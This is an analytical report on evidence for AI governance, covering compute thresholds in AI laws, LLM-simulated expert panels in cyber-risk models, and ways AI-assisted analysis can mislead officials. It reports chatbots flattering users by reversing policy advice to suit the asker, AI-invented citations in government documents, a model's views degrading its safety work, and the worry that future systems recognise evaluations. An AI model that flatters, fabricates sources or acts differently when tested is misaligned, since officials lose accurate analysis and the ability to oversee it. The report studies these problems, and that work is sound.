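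President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Those models can be dangerous in a narrow field with a thousandth of the compute. No experiment has established that danger begins at either threshold.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold every year. At the rate of progress cited in *GATE*, the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in two and a half years. A model that took 10^26 operations to train when California passed its law in September 2025 would take about 10^25 by early 2028. Developers can also give a finished model more compute while it works on a problem. Under GATE's default settings, a hundredfold increase in that compute makes up for a tenfold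 cut in training compute.

Regulators could test the state laws' definition by comparing the measured abilities of models on either side of 10^26 operations. If some of the world's most capable models fell below that threshold, the definition would fail, because the laws would not count them as "frontier models".

Such a test needs accurate figures for training compute, which outsiders may have to estimate. The largest training run cited in *GATE* is that of Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations. That estimate is based partly on the model's benchmark scores and partly on hardware details. Using benchmark scores to estimate compute already assumes that compute and ability rise together, which is the relationship being tested. If independent estimates can't establish whether a model exceeds the compute threshold, regulators depend on the developer's own count.

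The EU and California treat capable models below the compute threshold differently. The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold can argue that their model is safe enough to be exempt. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with high enough revenue must publish a safety framework. The law also requires a report with each new frontier model, but not with models below the threshold.

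A fixed number in a law can stay in force after the relationship that justified it no longer holds, as happened with credit ratings before 2008. A limit based on a company's total computing power would also cover the experiments behind better algorithms, though it would be less informative about any particular model. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

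## Risk estimates produced by language models

A compute threshold identifies large AI systems but does not measure how much harm they could do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced systems to estimate and model that harm with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that specialists do not agree on what they are.

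In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of the damage that attackers could do with AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models need thousands of estimates for which hardly any data exist. Human specialists estimated AI's effect for one model. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play a specialist and give estimates.

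### Four factors and two benchmarks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define each scenario by a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected damage in a year is a product of four factors:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

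If 10 groups make 200 attempts each, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected damage is $50 million. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the expected damage rises to $253 million, about five times as much.

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and fails if any of them fails. SaferAI's method has six steps:

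1. Estimate every factor for a world in which AI is of no use to attackers, from past cases and published statistics, and have a specialist review the values.
2. Link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI. SaferAI used Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws.
3. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range.
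4. Fit a probability distribution to each answer.
5. Pick an expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiply the values.
6. Repeat step 5 many times to get a range of possible yearly damage.

The risk estimates depend on the third step. Researchers can measure how many puzzles an AI system solves, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the four factors. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people, although several scenarios depend on deception. One of these, amateur phishing, shows the largest estimated increase in damage from the AI systems available in October 2025.

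Those systems are now out of date. The best results at the time were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved the institute's hardest simulated network. SaferAI also made estimates for an AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks, and these may now fit current systems better.

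### Nine specialists and five personas

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on the model of ransomware attacks against small companies, which has ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each had to give 50 estimates. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Such an exercise takes weeks or months.

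The LLM was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SaferAI wrote five personas for it, each with different skills, and ran only one round because a second had not improved the estimates. One specialist then checked the results for implausible values. The LLM also filled in the ransomware model, so Murray and colleagues could compare its estimates with the nine specialists'.

| Ransomware model | LLM estimates compared with human ones |
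|---|---|
| Chances of success | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total damage from AI | Much smaller, in places by a factor of more than ten |
| Disagreement within the group | Smaller |
| Uncertainty as AI improves | No clear pattern, whereas human uncertainty grew |

The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both groups saw the same starting values and a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If a step already succeeds 60 per cent of the time, everyone who expects AI to help must answer between 60 and 100. The number of attackers has no such limit. Differences also compound when the factors are multiplied. If an estimator puts each of the three unbounded factors 30 per cent lower, the total falls by 66 per cent.

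The specialists' estimates were also an imperfect benchmark. One specialist estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The LLM's instructions stated that an AI system able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones, yet some of the LLM's estimates fell as the tasks got harder.

In two of the nine models, access to the AI of October 2025 reduced the expected damage. Part of the reason is that, in the LLM's written explanations, AI tools got in the way of skilled attackers. The rest is a side effect of overconfidence. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI used a distribution with this average:

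average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the starting estimate has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 21, so the average is 5. The LLM raises the most likely value by 10 per cent, to 2.2, but narrows the range to between 1.5 and 3. The average falls to 2.2 because the narrower range excludes the extreme outcomes that had made up most of it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. The evidence supports their warning better than it supports such comparisons. Narrow ranges helped reverse the direction of the result in two scenarios, and a ranking of all nine relies mostly on LLM estimates, which SaferAI compared with a human panel's in only one scenario.

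### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps and 50 per cent of attackers succeed at each. The chance of completing all five depends on whether the same attackers succeed at each step.

| Relationship between the steps | Chance that all five succeed (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3 |
| Half the attackers are skilled and succeed at 90% of steps, the rest at 10% | 30 |
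| All succeed or all fail together | 50 |

This is the problem of default correlation in another form, and here too the separate probabilities cannot show which row is right.

SaferAI's method can handle this in principle, because it asks for the chance of each step given that the attacker has succeeded so far. In the second row, attackers who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so the correct answers are 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 per cent, which multiply to 30 per cent. An expert who forgets the condition and answers 50 per cent for every step gets 3 per cent, though each answer would look reasonable to a reviewer.

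The method has no such provision for the other factors. SaferAI summarised its work in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Jakub Kryś, one of the modellers, conceded that the models treat all parameters as independent. But profitable attacks attract more attackers. Suppose there are either 100 or 900 successful attacks in a year, and the average damage per attack is either $100,000 or $900,000, with equal probability in each case. If the two are independent, the expected total damage is $250 million. If they rise and fall together, it is $410 million.

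Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, consider the assumption of independence "rarely justified", since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists. Modellers keep making the assumption, they explain, because somebody must otherwise estimate a correlation for every pair of parameters, and five parameters have ten pairs while ten have 45. Kryś doubts that badly estimated correlations would improve the results. That is a good reason not to estimate all 45, but a modeller can still run the calculation at both extremes of correlation and publish the difference.

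A commenter named Fabien objected to the whole approach and preferred to ask experts directly how much damage to expect. He argued that attacks might multiply once they became profitable, and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew. Experts can allow for such reactions when they estimate a total, but a product of fixed factors leaves them out. Kryś replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may picture different scenarios without realising it when asked a broad one. He also valued being able to trace the total back to its causes.

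Fabien's best point was that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about the structure the organisers chose for the model. Averaging their narrow answers hides that disagreement. Kryś wants to ask both narrow and broad questions and use the broad answers to correct the detailed model. SaferAI had not yet done so because it lacked the time and money to pay specialists, so the dispute remains unresolved.

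### Testing LLM panels on benchmark scores

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) looked for evidence that risk estimates from LLMs can be trusted. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber paper. In their system, five LLM personas give estimates and reasons, another LLM summarises these without attribution, and the personas then revise their answers.

Nobody can observe the quantities the system is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz tested it on similar ones they could check. They took published results of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, removed one result at a time, and had five personas estimate it from the others in a single round. The table gives the results for two leading LLMs, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order. The last column shows the error from guessing the average of the remaining results.

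| Benchmark | Correlation with true results | Average error (points) | Error of simple guess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks and left only the numbers. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, which has three task types, the correlation within each type fell from 0.71 to 0.30. We would expect negative correlations from guesses near the average of the remaining results, because removing a high score lowers that average.

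The LLMs regained most of their accuracy once they had the names of the AI systems. One persona, for example, put GPT-4o at about 30 per cent because it was weaker than one named system and stronger than another. This reasoning is sensible and shows that the estimates respond to relevant evidence. But it relies on a familiar ranking of familiar systems, and no comparable ranking exists for estimating how many criminals would take up ransomware if AI improved.

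The BountyBench correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 partly reflect differences between types of task. AI systems repair flaws far more often than they find new ones, so an estimator who knew only the average for each type of task would reach a correlation of 0.79. The correlation within each type, 0.71, is a better measure of how well the LLMs distinguished between systems.

The personas' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The true value fell inside the range in 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, and the personas were not told how often a range should contain the true value. A score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, like the one used for COVID-19 forecasts, would be a fairer test. In a model like SaferAI's, however, ranges that are too narrow make the total look too certain.

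On CyberGym, the personas' estimates were most miscalibrated when the missing system outperformed every system they had seen, so they had to extrapolate. SaferAI's hardest questions always require extrapolation because they are about AI more capable than any yet in use.

### Accurate proxies and conflicting estimates

Lorenz and Fritz also gave both LLMs the questions about ransomware that SaferAI's nine specialists had answered. The LLMs' estimates were close to the specialists' for probabilities but not for the numbers of attackers and attempts. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI, and the last row gives their product.

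| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| All attempts | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

The estimated number of attacks is almost 19 times as high with one LLM as with the other. The two were about equally accurate on the benchmarks, so the proxy test doesn't help in choosing between them. A fixed correction wouldn't help either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the specialists in SaferAI's study and Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher ones.

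Lorenz and Fritz call accuracy on proxies a necessary condition. An LLM that could not predict benchmark results would be a poor candidate for estimating anything harder. One that can predict them is still only a candidate, because success on the proxy is weak evidence of success on the real task, just as a test over flat ground is weak evidence of how radioactive material would spread among hills.

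Adding personas adds little variety of opinion. In the first round, two personas run on the same LLM differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona run on two LLMs differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between LLMs was still 4.4. A panel of five personas is therefore more like one expert answering five times than five experts, and its final agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between LLMs.

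Discussion made one answer worse. SaferAI's instructions gave an average ransom of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30 per cent. The human experts estimated the average ransom among victims who pay. Four of the five personas in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The fifth Claude persona started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after the summary showed that it was unusually high. Its written explanation for the change did not mention that the question could be read in two ways. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the LLM's recorded reasoning and reworded the question. When they ran it again, every persona started within 6 per cent of $550,000.

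Human panels can misread questions too, and organisers can rarely afford to reconvene one. Lorenz and Fritz's experiments cost about $530 in total. They also used LLMs to repeat a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the LLMs' median was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the specialists. When Lorenz and Fritz added measurements made after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent. They claim that an old assessment can be updated this way, but not that the change was the right size.

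### Forecasts of questions with known answers

Forecasting real events is a stricter test than predicting benchmark results, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Lorenz and Fritz cite two studies from 2024 in which LLMs approached the accuracy of human crowds. One study let the LLMs search for information before answering, and the other combined forecasts from several LLMs. Today's LLMs are much more capable than the ones in those studies. ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of people and AI systems, is more current, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

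Backtesting, which tests forecasters on questions that have already been settled, is quick, but it has a flaw that human forecasting tournaments avoid. An LLM learns from text published up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and that text may include the outcomes of earlier events. Suppose an LLM forecasts 70 per cent of new questions correctly, but its training text contained the answers to 30 per cent of the backtest questions. It will score 79 per cent on the backtest and 70 per cent on new questions. Search tools can also leak answers, for example when someone has updated an old web page since the event.

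Lorenz and Fritz checked whether the LLMs in their test could have seen the benchmark results in training. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but some Cybench results came out before those cutoffs, so they asked the LLMs to recall the Cybench results without any other information.

| Average error on Cybench (points) | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
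|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Full test, all results | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Full test, only results published after the cutoff | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Memory of the results therefore explains little of the accuracy. The sea-level study came out years before both cutoffs, and Lorenz and Fritz concede that it may have been in the LLMs' training data. SaferAI's estimates have been public since December 2025, so a newer LLM may agree with the nine specialists only because their answers were in its training data.

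### Near-chance results on TASTE

Some judgments about AI risk, such as which line of safety research is worth pursuing, cannot be checked against a later outcome. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests LLMs on this kind of judgment. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by an LLM, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and an LLM has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

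The best LLM, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 per cent of the pairs, and almost all the others scored statistically close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the labels 77 per cent of the time. Even the 60 per cent score is weak evidence of skill, because guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, and they tested many LLMs. With only 92 pairs, each LLM's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which is too much to rank the LLMs.

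The gap between people and LLMs may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Before discussion and selection, estimated agreement among the researchers was 53 per cent. A reader of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the LLMs had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

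TASTE does not involve probability estimates, so it does not directly test LLM-simulated experts. However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it even though they were among the best systems at carrying out long tasks, which shows that ability on tasks with checkable answers need not carry over to judgments that lack such answers.

### Partial tests

Jackson and colleagues see no way to validate a whole model of catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. They also warn of circularity when LLMs estimate the dangers of LLMs, particularly if future systems can tell when they are being evaluated. They would keep LLM estimates but combine them with human oversight and other methods. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, adds that policymakers can handle uncertainty with tools that do not require a probability.

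The separate parts of a risk model are easier to test than the whole. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and compare their results on a task with those of people who work without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing these results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model, so that they remain independent evidence.

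Analysts can also test these estimates against records of actual damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly statistics show no effect, analysts can review the model. But victims often conceal attacks, sources disagree about the losses, and records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, analysts will find it harder to establish how much damage there would have been without it.

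## How AI-assisted analysis could mislead the people who govern AI

Officials who govern AI seldom run risk models. They read briefings, summaries and drafts, and language models now help to write some of these. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots to structure his thoughts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountable use of algorithms, then requested his prompts under freedom of information law. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. The UK's Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants access to ChatGPT.

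Analysis produced this way can mislead officials in at least five ways, and each needs its own test.

### Invented references in South Africa's draft policy

A language model produces a reference word by word, like any other text. The result can combine a plausible title, real researchers and an existing journal, even though the paper doesn't exist.

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after its Cabinet approved it. The draft would have created an AI regulator, an ethics board, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI when liability was unclear. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial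 Intelligence Policy* (2026), at least 10 per cent of the academic references did not exist.

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news service SAnews, quotes him calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". He later said he had given his department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft on, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). But he also admitted, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline. The reviewers had examined the proposals but did not check the evidence, much as *Nature*'s referees had read the climate damage paper without rerunning its code.

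*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes similar faults in reports that two other governments bought from the consulting firm Deloitte. A 526-page health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited papers that do not exist. A report on Australia's welfare system included an invented quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

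Deloitte said in both cases that correcting the citations did not change its findings. That can be true, because authors often settle on a recommendation first and look for references afterwards, and South Africa's drafters took many of their ideas from real documents, such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD's recommendation on AI. The defence fails when a finding depends on the cited source. Journalists found that Deloitte's Canadian report used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, and a conclusion of that kind has no support if the paper doesn't exist.

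Invented references are the easiest of these errors to detect. If 10 per cent of a long list is fictitious, checking 20 references at random gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20). Misread sources are harder to detect, because the paper exists and a reviewer has to read it to see that it does not support the claim. If an AI system has misread 2 per cent of the sources, a reviewer needs to read about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. It makes more sense to read every source cited for a number or a recommendation, and to sample the rest.

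### Agreement between models that share errors

Companies train AI models on much of the same public text, so the models can make the same mistakes. An official who checks an answer by asking several models could therefore trust one that is wrong. In April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the Trump administration's new tariffs and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove a chatbot supplied it. The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks, but an official who compared only their formulas would have found that they agreed.

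Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 71, on multiple-choice questions. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

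Adding more models therefore helps less than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the formula that reduced 20 correlated regions to about 1.5 independent ones in the climate damage study, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

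A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

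p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models.

| False claims each model accepts (%) | Correlation ρ | False claims both accept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 6.8 |

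Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations, for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using a method that reads a model's internal activity. Switching to a different family removes only 1.6 points of shared error in this example, while a modest gain in accuracy removes 3. The benefit of mixing families was just as small in their data, where 8.9 per cent of false claims got past both models when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same family. With another version of the same method, mixing families made the result slightly worse.

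In the models' written answers, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That figure depends on how many false claims the test contains, so it does not apply to a ministry's briefings.

These measurements probably make the problem look more specific to AI than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who miss a question also tend to choose the same one, and a few of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Agreement between models is also still useful. In the table's second row, one model accepts 20 per cent of the false claims and the pair accepts about 10 per cent. But it is a mistake to assume that the models err independently, which would put the pair's figure at 4 per cent, or to count nine opinions as nine independent ones.

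Gorbett and colleagues propose a test for shared errors that doesn't require the official to know the right answers. The official gives each system two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "at least half of the affected companies have fewer than 50 staff" and "more than half have 50 or more", and asks about them separately. If two systems both accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses shared errors when both systems accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the experiments, it caught 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The official can partly make up for this by adding questions on the same subject whose answers the ministry already knows.

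### Answers that follow the person asking

Developers train chatbots partly to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. This leads to sycophancy, in which a chatbot adjusts its answer to fit the user's stated or implied preferences.

AlgorithmWatch tested this with requests like those officials might write. In one example, a policy analyst asks a chatbot to answer two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a Social Democrat and one from that of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both offices want to know what the research most strongly supports. The chatbot wrote to the Social Democrat's office that strong regulation was better supported, and to Merz's office that the case against sweeping regulation was, both times with medium confidence.

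Each email also stated the office's own opinion, and the analyst asked the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the reversal could come from the party, the opinion or the instruction. AlgorithmWatch did not measure how often the reversal occurs. It also found cases in which such changes had no effect, or in which the chatbot pointed out that the user wanted support for a particular view.

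In a second test, AlgorithmWatch asked for a rating of the same argument for nuclear power and changed only its source, which was either an economics institute at ETH Zurich or the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The argument was rated 0.78 when attributed to the institute and 0.58 when attributed to the foundation, because it did not fit the foundation's usual position. Many people would do the opposite and take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone who usually opposes its conclusion. An official who knows that chatbots flatter their users would still not have predicted this error.

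A language model's advice can also depend on which country the question names. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that every model was more likely to recommend escalation in a crisis to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. CSIS attributes the difference to the training data. If the same bias affects advice about a rival's AI programme, American and Chinese officials could get different advice about equivalent situations. CSIS ran the test around the time OpenAI was introducing ChatGPT for government agencies, so current models may behave differently.

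Different advice to different countries can be appropriate, since a state with strong allies can take risks that an isolated one can't. Human advisers also tell ministers what they want to hear. But a minister usually knows an adviser's party, whereas a chatbot uses the same neutral tone whether it is answering a Social Democrat or a Christian Democrat.

The test is to change one detail, keep everything else the same and repeat the question many times, because chatbots vary their answers. If a chatbot gives each of two answers half the time, two single runs will contradict each other half the time, whatever names they contain. But if the answer favours regulation in 14 of 20 runs for one party and 6 of 20 for the other, the party's name very probably affects the answer. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 40 such tests.

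### Developers that measure their own progress

Governments that want to know how fast AI is advancing depend largely on the companies that develop it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on AI's role in AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Those companies now use their own models to produce some of the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* relied on ratings by the company's own models to estimate that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

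Anthropic has conflicting interests in how high the figure is. Rapid progress attracts investors and supports its chief executive's call to slow the whole industry, but brings the company closer to the thresholds in its own safety policy. A model's views can also lower the quality of the safety work it does, as OpenAI reported in November 2026.

The rise in the estimated share of work led by Claude is more credible than the estimate for either month. If the rating models had wrongly credited Claude with 10 per cent of the work that people led, the February estimate would have been about 10 per cent even if Claude had led nothing. It was below 1 per cent. A constant bias towards Claude therefore can't explain the rise, as long as Anthropic rated both months in the same way. A bias that grew as the work became harder to attribute could explain part of it.

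METR, which tests AI systems, has provided an outside check on a related measure. It spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

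Whether the pace has doubled matters because Anthropic had used that figure in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true value could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public sentence was consistent with that number, but it suggested to readers a clear answer to a question the data could not settle.

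METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) thought that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the wording and framing of its questions.

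Even an accurate measurement of how much AI raises staff productivity does not by itself show how much it speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if its staff's productivity gain from AI were about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speedup of the staff's labour would be enough. If the observed gain is fourfold, the company is a tenth of the way to a doubling by its own estimate and almost there by Redwood's, so a regulator who received only the fourfold figure would not know whether to worry.

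Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It leaves less room for judgement than a model's ratings do, because it is calculated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies each adopt common limits based partly on this loss, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its models more capable at that stage without changing their pretraining loss.

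Self-measurement is still better than nothing, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish its disagreement. A regulator could test the 26 per cent figure by having outside reviewers classify a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. With 400 items, the reviewers' estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and those evaluators could review the sample.

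The public would also need to see the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. A rating system's error rate would not help competitors much, so a government could reasonably insist on its publication.

### Analysis that arrives faster than the checks

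Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its officials, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. If a reviewer needed five minutes per message, checking them all would take 2,500 hours, or a week's work for about 67 people. Hiring that many reviewers would be impractical, but checking a 1 per cent sample would take only 25 hours.

Outside reviews of AI companies are slow too. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic is advancing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. Corrections take even longer. South Africa withdrew its draft after 16 days, but Malatsi does not expect a new one to be ready until March 2027.

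AI also does not make the outcomes that would show whether an analysis was right arrive any sooner. A ministry could generate fifty forecasts for 2030 in one afternoon, but it could not score any of them until 2030. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar point from Anthropic, that even an AI that improves itself would have to wait decades to find out what a drug does over decades of use.

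The volume may matter less than it seems, because most of those 30,000 messages influenced no decision. Officials only have to check the analysis behind a decision, and software can do some of the checking, such as looking up whether a reference exists. The danger is greatest when nobody knows which parts came from AI. British guidance tells officials to review and validate AI output, but AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes the reviewer can identify it. A summary may pass from a junior official to a senior one and then to the minister, each believing that someone else has checked it.

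A department can find out whether AI analysis is arriving too fast to check properly by logging which AI output each decision relied on, who checked that output and on what date. The analysis is arriving too fast if the checks regularly come after the decisions, or if random samples of the outputs contain more errors each quarter.

### The case for using it

These faults matter because officials lack a well-tested alternative. Human analysis of AI risk is largely untested too. The nine specialists who estimated the damage from AI-assisted ransomware contradicted themselves in places, and no later outcome has shown whether they were right. A ministry that bans AI-assisted analysis will often get a hurried briefing by one overworked official, or no analysis at all.

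Ministries can also test AI systems in ways that would not work with people. An official can ask a chatbot the same question 20 times within minutes, with a different party's name in half of them, whereas a human adviser would remember the earlier questions. It is just as easy to change one assumption and have the chatbot repeat the whole analysis. Reconvening a panel of specialists to do the same can take months. The Bennett School at Cambridge and the German government both advise officials to try several prompts for the same task.

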